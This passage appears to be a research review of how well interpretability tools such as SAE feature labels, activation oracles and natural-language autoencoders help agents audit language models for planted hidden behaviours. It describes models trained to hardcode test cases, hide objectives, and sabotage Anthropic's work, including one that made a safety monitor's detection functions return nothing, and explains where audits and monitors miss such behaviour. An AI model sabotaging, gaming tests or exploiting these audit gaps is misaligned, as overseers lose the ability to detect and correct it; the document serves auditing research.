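Even so, the effect is probably real, since the transcripts show a sensible route from the labels to the discovery. I can't tell how much the labels revealed about this particular target, because "AI governance" is a natural label for prompts that ask an AI what it hides from its developers. Producing the same list from the unmodified Llama model would settle the question. If the same labels appeared, the agent's success would have come from a lucky hint. The labels also didn't have to be accurate, because the agent confirmed the behaviour by chatting with the target,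 much as the 2025 agent confirmed its lead about bottled water.

On the Hardcode Test Cases target, the agents failed despite the label about competitive programming problems, which was at least as informative as one about AI governance. None of the 50 prompts contains a programming problem, although a few mention debugging or source code, so the programming label should have stood out more.

The two targets differ in how far the topic is from the trigger. A question about a specific AI law is enough to bring out the bias against regulation, so an agent that knows the topic will soon find the behaviour. The Hardcode target cheats on impossible problems, so an agent that asks for help with ordinary puzzles won't see the cheating. To catch it, the agent has to think of setting a problem that can't be solved and then read the code closely.

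A more accurate label would hardly have helped, because even a perfect description of the text that activates this feature would mention programming problems but not cheating on them. A description of the feature's effect on the target's output might have helped, but the published labels describe the activating text instead. If the label is still accurate for the fine-tuned model, which the researchers did not test, the agent is mostly to blame for this failure.

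Contextual Optimism is a different kind of failure. No white-box tool, including the SAE tool, helped the agent find it. The target changes its behaviour for Anthropic researchers, but no user in the fixed prompts claims to be one. If the relevant features stay inactive on those prompts, even good labels for them can't appear in the list. Scaffolded user sampling, which has the target write the user's messages, succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of this target and 14 of 16 on another. The target wrote as an Anthropic researcher because its training conversations were full of them.

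### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested each tool's output without the agent, in what they call static evaluations. In one, Haiku reads all of a tool's output in a single prompt and names ten candidate behaviours. In the other, Sonnet 4.5 is told the true behaviour and judges whether each piece of output would help an auditor who didn't know it. A target passes this test if Sonnet judges at least 10% of the pieces helpful. Some tools that did well on these tests did not improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

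For the SAE tool, part of the gap may come from the tests themselves. The static evaluations use one prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent's tool returns labels from 50 prompts, so the agent must search a much longer list with more irrelevant labels. The judge in the second test also knows what to look for, which an auditor would not know if nobody had planted the behaviour. For example, a label about competitive programming looks like strong evidence to a reader who already knows that the target cheats at programming.

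Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. The first is that agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. Scaffolded text completion reliably brings out certain behaviours in the document-trained targets, but agents with the plain version found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. When agents could prefill the target's replies, they often wrote an opening that the target would have chosen anyway. None of these agent errors involves feature labels. The SAE tool leaves less room for this kind of mistake because one call returns its whole list, but agents can still skim the list or test only the first idea they get from it.

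The second reason is that a noisy tool can distract an agent from questions it would otherwise have asked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as default agents. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which default agents almost never raised. Steering the target towards honesty was worse, because steered targets often confessed to faults they didn't have. On the document-trained targets with SFT, the agent did 5 percentage points worse with Petri and 11 points worse with honesty steering.

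A false confession is bad evidence, as a false feature label would be, but the agent also shows bad judgement by spending so much of its budget on the lead. The Petri runs suggest that accurate text can distract agents too, since a summary may describe a conversation correctly but concern something other than the planted behaviour. Agents could open the full transcript behind any summary, but this did not prevent the problem. An SAE tool that returned activating examples might have the same problem.

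The researchers mention SAE feature lists under this heading in the March post. The lists are long, and an agent has to decide which features are relevant without knowing what it is looking for. This would be hard even if every label were true. False labels would make it harder, but nobody has counted how many of the false leads that agents followed began with a false label.

The third reason is that having evidence is easier than drawing the right conclusion from it. The Hardcode runs are one example, and the runs on the Increasing Pep target are another. This target gets drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries, written by another model, described the growing enthusiasm accurately and specifically. Agents read them and mistook the behaviour for sycophancy, so the error was entirely the agents'.

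### Label accuracy as an untested variable

Sheshadri and colleagues varied the behaviour, the training method and the tool, but every SAE run used the same published labels. The small average effect of the SAE tool therefore doesn't show whether the labels were good. The labels may have been accurate but mishandled by the agent, or they may have been faulty, in which case better labels might have helped much more.

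A direct test would keep the agent, the targets and the features fixed and change only the text of the labels. One group of runs would use the published labels. A second would use the same labels shuffled among the features, so that each one was fluent but false. A third would use new labels written from the features' activity in the target itself. If the agent did as well with the shuffled labels as with the real ones, the labels would contribute nothing. If the new labels beat the published ones, the difference would measure the loss from fine-tuning. The filters also use the labels, so they would have to run again for each set.

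This test could be run with the published models and agent. With 896 runs in each group, it could detect differences of about five percentage points. Limiting it to the document-trained targets with SFT, where labels are most likely to help, would leave 224 runs and raise the smallest detectable difference to about nine points. The smaller test would probably miss the effect on all but a few behaviours.

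AuditBench comes closest to varying the descriptions with its activation oracle. The tool queries the oracle five times about each token, at layer 40, using the same question. The answers are new text about the target's own activations, whereas an SAE label is a stored summary of examples from the original Llama model. In the March post, the oracle was the best white-box tool and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours in the document-trained targets with SFT. In the current figures, it also beat the SAE tool on Anti-AI Regulation, by 14 runs to 8.

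These results don't show that fresh descriptions are better than stale ones, because the oracle also reads a different layer, describes the whole activation instead of 50 separate features, and has its answers filtered at a different setting. The agent cannot check those answers, which are written by a model. The researchers found some of them too general or too noisy to guide an investigation, and these are common faults in feature labels too.

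### An agent that reads activation differences

An agent can use a target's internals without any feature labels. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) built one for *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their method compares the target with the model from which its developers trained it. Both models read the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts, and the researchers average the difference between their activations at the middle layer:

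$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{x} \left( h^{\text{ft}}_j(x) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x) \right)$$

where $h^{\text{ft}}_j$ and $h^{\text{base}}_j$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models at token $j$. The web texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so whatever remains in $\bar{\delta}_j$ is a change that the fine-tuning made everywhere.

They turn the difference into text in two ways. One lists the tokens the difference most resembles. The other adds a scaled copy of it to the target's activations while the target answers 20 ordinary requests. One target had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. Its list contained "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the difference added, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something about cat coffee.

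The agent, which runs on GPT-5, receives the token lists and a steered and an unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests. It can then send a limited number of prompts to both models. Another model grades the agent's final description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 roughly means that the agent identified the general subject, and a grade of 4 or more requires specific details.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
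|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% of targets | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, best version | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 33 targets included models trained on false facts, models trained on bad advice, and models that play a game in which they hide a word.

This is a far larger benefit from white-box access than any in AuditBench, but the absence of SAE labels is only one of several possible reasons. The agent also used a stronger language model and had the original model for comparison, which the SAE tool lacks. The targets had not been through training designed to stop confessions, and the models that hide a word openly admit to playing a game. The grading was also more lenient. An agent that concluded from SAE labels that the Hardcode target's training involved programming problems might earn a 2 on a scale like this one, but it would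 fail in AuditBench.

The fall from 91% to 30% resembles the third cause of the tool-to-agent gap. For a target trained on false facts about baking cakes, the agent correctly inferred that the training concerned technical cooking instruction, but its description scored only a 3. The activation differences revealed the subject, but the specific false claims were much harder to recover.

Steered answers have a clear advantage over labels because they are the target's own output, not a labelling model's description. If steering makes a target talk about stocks in answer to an unrelated question, an agent may misjudge why, but it still sees exactly what the target said. Token lists are less direct, since between 20% and 80% of the tokens in the best lists were relevant to the training.

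Minder and colleagues warn that this success depends on how narrow the training was. When every training example concerns the same subject, the model seems to learn a constant bias towards it, which is visible even on random text. They trained new target models on the same documents mixed with ordinary web text. Adding one part web text to ten parts documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal parts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Training in the style of a general chat assistant left little or no trace.

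That result may also matter for AuditBench, where ordinary conversation makes up half of the transcripts for each behaviour. If the mixture weakened the traces in those targets, that would help explain why white-box tools did badly on them, although the two studies mixed in different kinds of text. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the same work as a reason to think their targets may be easier to audit than models in which a bad behaviour arises more diffusely.

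Comparing a target model with its original also shows every change made by training, while an auditor wants to find only the dangerous one. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* raises this objection to earlier comparisons. Its white-box method takes the difference between the two models' weights and keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix, because the paper finds that the planted change is concentrated there. The method avoids errors in feature descriptions because it doesn't use them, but it needs access to the original model.

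## Behaviour nobody planted: counterfactual tests and audits before release

In the auditing games, researchers had planted the behaviour, so they could score an agent against a known answer. Models also do odd things that nobody planted, and for these there is no known answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, obtained answers by editing prompts and recording whether the odd behaviour went away. When they tested agents on the results, those that could read feature descriptions did no better than those that read only the conversation.

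### Answers measured by editing prompts

Their pipeline is called CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps.

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour. When it finds some, it writes a yes/no question that can be answered from a single response, and this question stays the same from then on.
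3. An agent edits the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times in different ways, and draws 30 new responses after each edit. Another model answers the fixed question for every response, so each edit has a measured rate.
4. Judge models score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a whole number from zero up to one less than `max`, then adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, claiming the highest value was 9. When the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Removing the rest of the script made no difference, and adding a comment explaining what the parameters do barely helped.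 Gemma apparently inferred the range from the parameter names instead of working it out from the code.

The agent's written explanation may still be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues don't treat it as the truth. They test only on the measurements, in the form of claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15. With 30 responses behind each rate, the standard error of a difference between two rates is at most

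$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{30} + \frac{0.25}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

so a shift of 50 points is almost four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. The false claims aren't easy to spot, because they come from edits that the investigating agent itself thought worth trying.

The researchers then removed claims with a vague mechanism, claims that did not hold up when another agent repeated the edit, and claims whose edit changed several things at once. For Gemma 3 27B, this reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294, of which about half were true.

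### Five tool calls and no gain

In the test, a predictor agent reads the transcript and one claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations.

- With an SAE, the predictor picks up to 32 tokens and gets the 15 most active features at each, with their published descriptions.
- With an activation oracle, it picks a passage and asks a question about the activations there.
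- With a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a system trained to turn an activation into English text from which the activation can be rebuilt, it picks up to 32 tokens and gets a description of the activation at each.

The SAE tool avoids two weaknesses of the one in *AuditBench*, because the agent chooses where to look and the labels are for the model under test rather than an earlier version of it.

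The scores below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
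| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly hurt Gemini. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the tokens per call from 16 to 64, but for Opus the change in AUROC always lay between −0.012 and +0.004. They also found no gain after having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, or when they repeated the test on a second target, Qwen3-8B, and on the unfiltered claims.

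The tools may not have helped because the transcript already contained everything a predictor could know. In the test on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, the researchers checked for this by looking only at claims on which the transcript-only predictor was unsure. Its score on those claims fell to 0.78, and the tools still didn't help. Some of the remaining claims may be impossible to predict without running the edit, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score.

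Label error probably affected the SAE results. The labels for Gemma came from Neuronpedia, where Meng and colleagues found that about half the labels on coherent features were wrong. But the oracle and the NLA don't use those labels, and they did no better.

### The missing link between feature and behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed mostly because their outputs didn't show causation, not because they were inaccurate. Each claim links something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, to a behaviour, and the predictor needed to know whether one caused the other. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both, but the predictor could already see both in the transcript.

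The researchers used a language-model judge to look for such statements in the NLA's outputs, then checked the flagged outputs by hand. They found the causal link stated for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). The rate was still only 1.2% when the judge read the NLA's description of every token in the transcript, so the agents' choice of where to look does not explain the low rate. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

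This analysis covers only the NLA. SAE labels seem even less likely to describe a causal link, because each label describes a single feature, usually through the text that activates it. Fifteen accurate labels at a token can show that the model represents parameter names and numerical ranges, but not that the names caused the wrong range.

The predictors did use what they read. Each tool changed the yes/no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, an overall loss of about two points.

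In one case the shift towards "no effect" was right. A user asked for the best small model for a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must answer questions in natural language, which might have led Gemma to recommend a different model. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that write text and models that only encode it, so the predictor lowered its probability that the edit would have an effect from 0.50 to 0.25.

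The same reasoning failed on a prompt about a tabloid headline, in which a star of the television series *Gilligan's Island* "gave the crew more than expected". Gemma wrote a story about secret charity. The NLA described the word "crew" only as part of a 1960s television show, so the predictor concluded that replacing it with "fans" would not change the story, but the replacement removed the charity story. An agent can't safely infer that something plays no part in the model's behaviour just because a readout doesn't mention it.

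A readout can also mislead by what it contains. In another task, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool. At that name, the NLA described the model as giving examples of famous streamers. Because xQc is a famous streamer, the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect. Its probability that the change would matter fell from 0.56 to 0.32. In fact, Gemma had copied the default, and changing it eliminated the behaviour. The NLA may well have correctly described what Gemma associated with the name, but that association was not why Gemma used it.

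The researchers chose these cases from earlier runs of the test as illustrations, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

In a related experiment, the researchers trained target models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. The explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate, because the specific predictions in them were often wrong.

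### Why the result may not hold for audits

All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. A planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt. For example, when researchers had trained a model to keep a word secret, they could find the word by looking for concepts that were active at the start of the assistant's turn but appeared nowhere in the conversation. The reward-model feature that was active on a question about wedding rings is the same kind of signal. When nobody planted the behaviour, its cause is usually something in the prompt, so a correct description of that cause doesn't look unusual.

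The test also excluded any tool that changes the target, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Steering comes close to that. An auditor, however, can use such tools. The result therefore applies to reading activations, and does not show whether feature descriptions help an agent decide what to steer.

In a post about their work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss how far it applies to Anthropic's own pre-release audits. Most behaviours in their test are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd turn in a story, whereas audits look at behaviour like writing code to fool a grader. A model may represent such behaviour more clearly, which would make it easier to read. Auditors can also concentrate on the few readouts that are unusually specific or surprising, while the test averages over all of them. And auditors often want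 to know what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was concealing something, rather than what would have happened under a different prompt.

The researchers themselves weaken the last of these reasons. Suppose an audit finds that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, and their test suggests that readouts are poor evidence for such counterfactual claims. They also note that the readouts' failure on simple behaviours with checkable causes is not encouraging for harder ones.

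Interpretability tools might still be useful for generating ideas, even if they can't show which one is right. The researchers tested this on four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. For every case and both models, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. The comparison is still useful because a lead from a feature description is worth less if an auditor would have thought of it anyway.

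### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the way researchers train NLAs gives no assurance that their explanations are true. An NLA has two parts, both built from copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, reads an activation $h$ and writes a few short phrases about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those phrases and produces an activation $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$, and the usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

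$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The NLAs that Anthropic researchers built for three Claude models score between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Suppose the verbaliser writes that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second half is a claim about what the state does. The training objective has no term for whether that claim is true, so replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed activation.

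Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared to activate a Texas feature before answering "Austin". Researchers replaced the Texas feature with a California feature, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the description "Texas" had been wrong, the swap would probably have failed.

The Anthropic researchers ran a test that bears on truth, in which they deleted individual claims from the NLA's text and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones. But deleting a false claim close to the real topic also did more damage than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the real topic, and that truth matters only because true claims tend to be closest.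 Moreover, every deleted claim was about the text the model had read, not about what the model was doing with it.

Editing the descriptions gives stronger evidence. In a simple test of reward hacking, the researchers changed an NLA description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" and steered the target model with the resulting difference in the reconstructed activations, which changed its answers. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the model's internal state to its choice, but they note that an instruction or a habit would respond in the same way as a belief, so the result doesn't show that the state is a belief.

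Šekrst and Geld report no new experiments, so they can't show how often the explanatory half of a description is false. They do show that a good reconstruction score is no reason to believe that half, just as a good detection score is no evidence of what an SAE feature does to the output. The Anthropic researchers advise reading NLA text for recurring themes and confirming it by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that auditors lack such confirmation in the cases where they most want the tool. If a model hides an objective that nobody planted, there is no record of it to compare with the text.

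They propose reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of each description separately, testing a sample of the explanatory parts by changing the model, and publishing the error rate on claims that can be checked as a minimum estimate of the error rate on those that can't. With the parts reported separately, an auditing agent could immediately tell which one the score supports.

Despite the critique, NLAs may still be useful in auditing. An agent with an NLA found the cause of the hidden-objective model's odd behaviour without access to the training data, which no human team had managed in the 2025 game. For this, the NLA's text has to point to reward models, but it doesn't have to be right about how the target model uses them.

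### Feature descriptions in system cards

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model and its safety tests, gave interpretability a small role. Anthropic called its alignment assessment a first pilot that left out most of the interpretability tools it expected to matter later. The assessment found no sign of a hidden goal. To support this finding, Anthropic listed "lightweight interpretability pilots" along with behavioural evidence from interviews with the model, simulated opportunities to misbehave, prefill attacks and reviews of training behaviour. For the automated audits alone, Anthropic collected 414 transcripts from the final model, and staff spent at least 20 hours reading transcripts from several versions.

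A year later, interpretability played a larger role. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with SAE features, activation oracles and attribution graphs as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Attribution graphs trace how features contribute to one another and to the answer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 describe using such tools on questions that have no known answer, such as whether a model suspects a test without saying so, or whether it is reasoning about the system that will grade it. They add that most of these examples come with warnings about how far to trust them.

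The card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a search of training transcripts based on feature activity. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, describes an automatic process that flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation was in the top 1%. The process found manipulation, security bypasses, and episodes of rule-breaking in which features for guilt were active. A wrong label does limited harm here, because a person can read a flagged transcript to see what the model did, whether or not "guilt" is the right word for the feature.

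The claim that the model felt or represented guilt depends much more on the label. Steering can support part of it. According to the summary, steering Mythos Preview with vectors for positive emotions increased its destructive actions, and steering with vectors for negative emotions reduced them. This shows that the vectors affect behaviour, but not that a particular SAE feature labelled "guilt" has the same effect.

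The summary also describes a tool, much like an NLA's verbaliser, that puts the activation at a single token into words. The tool may invent its output, but according to the summary, a concept it mentions consistently across several tokens counts as solid evidence. Repetition does make random invention less likely. But one model wrote all the mentions, and neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so the model would also repeat a systematic misreading, as with the two refund clusters.

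A case from the development of Claude Opus 4.6 had better support. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. Researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. These examples support the conclusion independently of the descriptions. It is less clear how much the NLA contributed, since this is one of the four causes that the older Claude models could guess. Opus 4.1 named it among its first three guesses in all 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 6.

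Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards lack this comparison with someone who read only the transcript. Without it, a reader can't tell how much of a conclusion came from the interpretability tool and how much was already visible in the transcript. Agreement between the tool and the transcript still has some value as confirmation, but the researchers recommend separating what the transcript shows from what only the tool shows, and treating causal claims based on tool outputs as suggestive.

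### An audit that relied on transcripts

The saboteur audit of January 2026 shows how much an audit can find from transcripts alone. Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of an internal Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and kept two benign versions for comparison. The researchers planted these behaviours but did not train the saboteurs to hide them. Their audit was a lighter form of the one Anthropic runs on its own models before release.

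Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher then had two hours to judge the five models. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. He was convinced by misbehaviour he could read in the transcripts. For example, one model was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor and instead made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. The researchers don't describe using any interpretability tool to reach these verdicts, so feature descriptions seem to have played no part.

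Petri's summaries lost information. Without the human, Petri caught only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. Its notes on single transcripts almost always identified the sabotage by the other two, but it was missing from the overall reports, and average scores didn't reveal it because the benign models also misbehaved in various ways. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. One of the most useful scores was for bizarre behaviour in general, a vague category that was still good enough for choosing what to read.

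The researchers warn that a saboteur making subtle errors that look like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. Feature descriptions might help more in that case, because the transcripts would contain less evidence, but this audit can't show whether they would.

### A second labelling pass over training runs

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, make alliances and break them. They then compared language-model summaries with SAE labels as ways to find how the model's behaviour had changed during training, using thousands of transcripts.

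Yan and colleagues fed the game transcripts to a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and tagged the text with an SAE for that model, so the labels in this study don't describe the trained model's internals. They measured how each feature's activity on the player's own messages and reasoning rose or fell over training, and a language model described the features that changed most.

Many of these descriptions were accurate but useless on their own, so the researchers added a second pass called Meta-Autointerp. A language model rates how much each description could reveal about the player's behaviour, and the method drops those rated below 3 out of 5. Another prompt then groups features that are active in similar contexts and seem to capture similar behaviour. One group of four features, including "empire" and "royal titles", showed that the model, which was playing France, had increasingly adopted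 the persona of Napoleon.

Grouping labels can reduce the effect of one wrong label, because one out of four probably won't determine what the group is about, but grouping can't correct a mistake that all four share.

The researchers validated the resulting hypotheses in two ways, which gave different rankings. First, three experts rated each hypothesis on whether it was helpful and whether they could apply it to new examples. Second, the researchers tested how accurately three language models could identify the earlier of two short passages, one from early and one from late in training, with and without the hypothesis. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved the models' accuracy.

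| Source of the hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated easy to apply | Passed the early/late test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of transcripts | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 (90%) |

Although the summaries helped least in the test, the experts liked them best. A description that reads well to a specialist may therefore be a poor guide to the data, and an agent that judges labels by how sensible they sound could be misled.

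The test suits features better than summaries, because a feature responds to something local, such as a royal title, that fits in a 250-token passage, while a summary may describe a strategy that unfolds over a whole game. The researchers also chose one passage of each pair from places where the hypothesis applied, but they report that the average gain hardly changed when they drew both at random. The figure for single features is harder to accept, because none of the three examples the paper gives for that group is statistically significant.

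The hypotheses helped people less than they helped the language models. In a second study, 32 volunteers took the same early/late test on 18 hypotheses. One about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 points, but one about using foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because some of the passages contained no foreign language. A similar hypothesis had raised the language models' accuracy by 34 points. The study collected 277 responses, about 15 per hypothesis, so the standard error of each accuracy could be as large as 13 points, and individual results are weak evidence. The researchers conclude that even features that seem interesting can be worse than useless to a human reader.

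They also gave ten of the grouped hypotheses to an untrained copy of the model as instructions. Its average game score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, or 14.2%. Yan and colleagues report a t-statistic of 2.91 and a p-value of 0.006 for this gain, and say that they played ten games in each condition. If the spreads they give are standard deviations, those statistics correspond to twenty games in each condition. With ten, the t-statistic would be

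$$\frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{\dfrac{8.06^2 + 2.24^2}{10}}} \approx 2.06$$

and the p-value would be slightly above 0.05. Even a secure gain would show only that the described behaviours help to win, and some of the credit might belong to any sensible advice about the game.

One feature's label suggested that the model had begun to send duplicate messages, which made sense because training rewarded each message. While investigating, the researchers noticed that the model was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A plain text search confirmed both patterns. This search was the simplest check in the study and the most convincing, since its counts would hold even if the labels were wrong.

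## Can an agent tell that a description is wrong?

The text search that confirmed the duplicate messages worked because it didn't depend on the label. Most labels are harder to check, because a label like "deception" or "expired entitlements" gives the agent no fixed phrase to search for. The agent can still doubt the label because of its wording, reject it after reading the passages that activate the feature, or refute it by running an experiment on the feature. There is good evidence that models can reject and refute labels when researchers tell them to examine a particular feature, but almost none that an agent does so on its own during an audit.

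### Doubting a label from its wording

An agent can recognise some bad labels from their wording alone. "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres" suggests that the labelling model found no pattern to describe. Meng and colleagues gave a language-model judge rules that also cover less obvious cases. The judge scores a label's specificity from 1 to 5, and it can give no more than 2 to a list of unrelated words or to a phrase like "words with subsequent context", which would fit almost any word. An investigator agent could apply the same rules to a list of labels with very little computation.

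These rules miss a false label that is specific and fluent, such as "discount codes and promotions" on feature 4117. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) found that a labelling model can write false descriptions that still score well.

The counterfactual tests by Karvonen and colleagues give some indirect evidence about how agents treat unhelpful text. An agent that recognised such text would ignore it and lose no accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost almost none, but Gemini 3.1 Pro became clearly less accurate with SAE labels and with the NLA's descriptions, so it must have given them too much weight. The other two may have noticed that the descriptions were unhelpful, or may simply have relied on the transcript. The study can't separate these explanations, and it didn't record which descriptions were false.

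An agent can also start from the dictionary's error rate. In the dictionary that Meng and colleagues sampled, about one in nine features had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. An agent that knew this would treat every unchecked label as probably unreliable, however sensible it sounded. The rate differs between dictionaries and layers, so the agent would need the rate for the dictionary and layer it was using.

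### Comparing a label with its examples

One feature in a Gemma 3 27B dictionary is labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The wording isn't suspicious, but the most active token in the feature's activating examples is consistently "forever". Another feature, labeled "energetic social activities and atmospheres", is consistently most active on "lively". Anyone reading the examples would quickly see that both labels are broader than the evidence supports.

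Meng and colleagues automated this comparison. They needed reliable labels to train their own model, so they had an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, check the published labels in two rounds.

1. For each feature, they collected up to 12 different examples with the highest activations. They cut each one to 18 tokens on either side of the most active token, and marked that token and any others with at least 60% of its activation.
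2. The judge decided for each example whether the label covered the marked token. It also scored how consistent the marked tokens were with one another, ignoring the label, and how specific the label was.
3. A label passed the first round if both scores were at least 3 out of 5 and it covered at least 75% of the examples.
4. The second round repeated the test on the first eight examples with stricter limits. Both scores had to be at least 4, and the label had to cover seven of the eight.

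The judge is told to explain the marked token, not the general topic of the passage, and to remember that a language model processes text from left to right, so words after the marked token can't have caused the activation. Both instructions would help any agent that reads examples.

The paper doesn't give the pass rate, but the sizes of its training sets imply a range. For the layer 31 dictionary that the researchers also sampled by hand, they set aside 2,200 labels for testing and trained on 12,000. They would have trained on 24,000 if enough had passed. So between 14,200 and 26,200 of about 262,000 labels passed, or 5% to 10%. The researchers had found 11.5% of labels accurate by hand, so the judge seems about as strict as a person or stricter. At layer 16, at least 19% passed.

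The researchers then read 50 of the labels that had passed and found them generally consistent with their examples. Even if all 50 had been right, the true error rate among passing labels could be as high as 6%. They didn't check the rejected labels, so they don't know how many good ones the judge threw out. That hardly matters for training data, but in an audit, the rejected labels could include the only one that points to the hidden behaviour.

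Like anyone who reads the strongest examples, the judge can't catch a mistake that those examples encourage. It would probably pass the label about buffers, which doesn't cover Buffy, and the label "third-person singular verbs" for the feature that is active on "Hates".

The check takes about 440 tokens per feature (twelve examples of 37 tokens each), so an agent could read the examples for 300 features in about 130,000 tokens. None of these tokens would count against its budget in *AuditBench*.

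As a different kind of check, an agent could compare a published label with a description written by the model that Meng and colleagues trained on the approved labels. This model works from the feature's direction alone, without any activating examples, so an unlucky choice of examples for one feature can't mislead it. In the best configuration, however, its description agreed with the label on only 56.1% of 1,000 features whose labels had passed the strictest version of the filter. At layer 53, they agreed on 24.5%. Disagreement is therefore common even when the label is good, so it would be a poor reason to reject one. Agreement is better evidence, but it isn't fully independent because the model learned to write descriptions from published labels.

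### Dropping labels that predict badly

An agent can skip the examples if somebody has already measured how well each label predicts its feature. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used such a measurement to select features for a detector of AI-written text in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted the detector's reasons to be readable, so they excluded every feature whose label scored too low.

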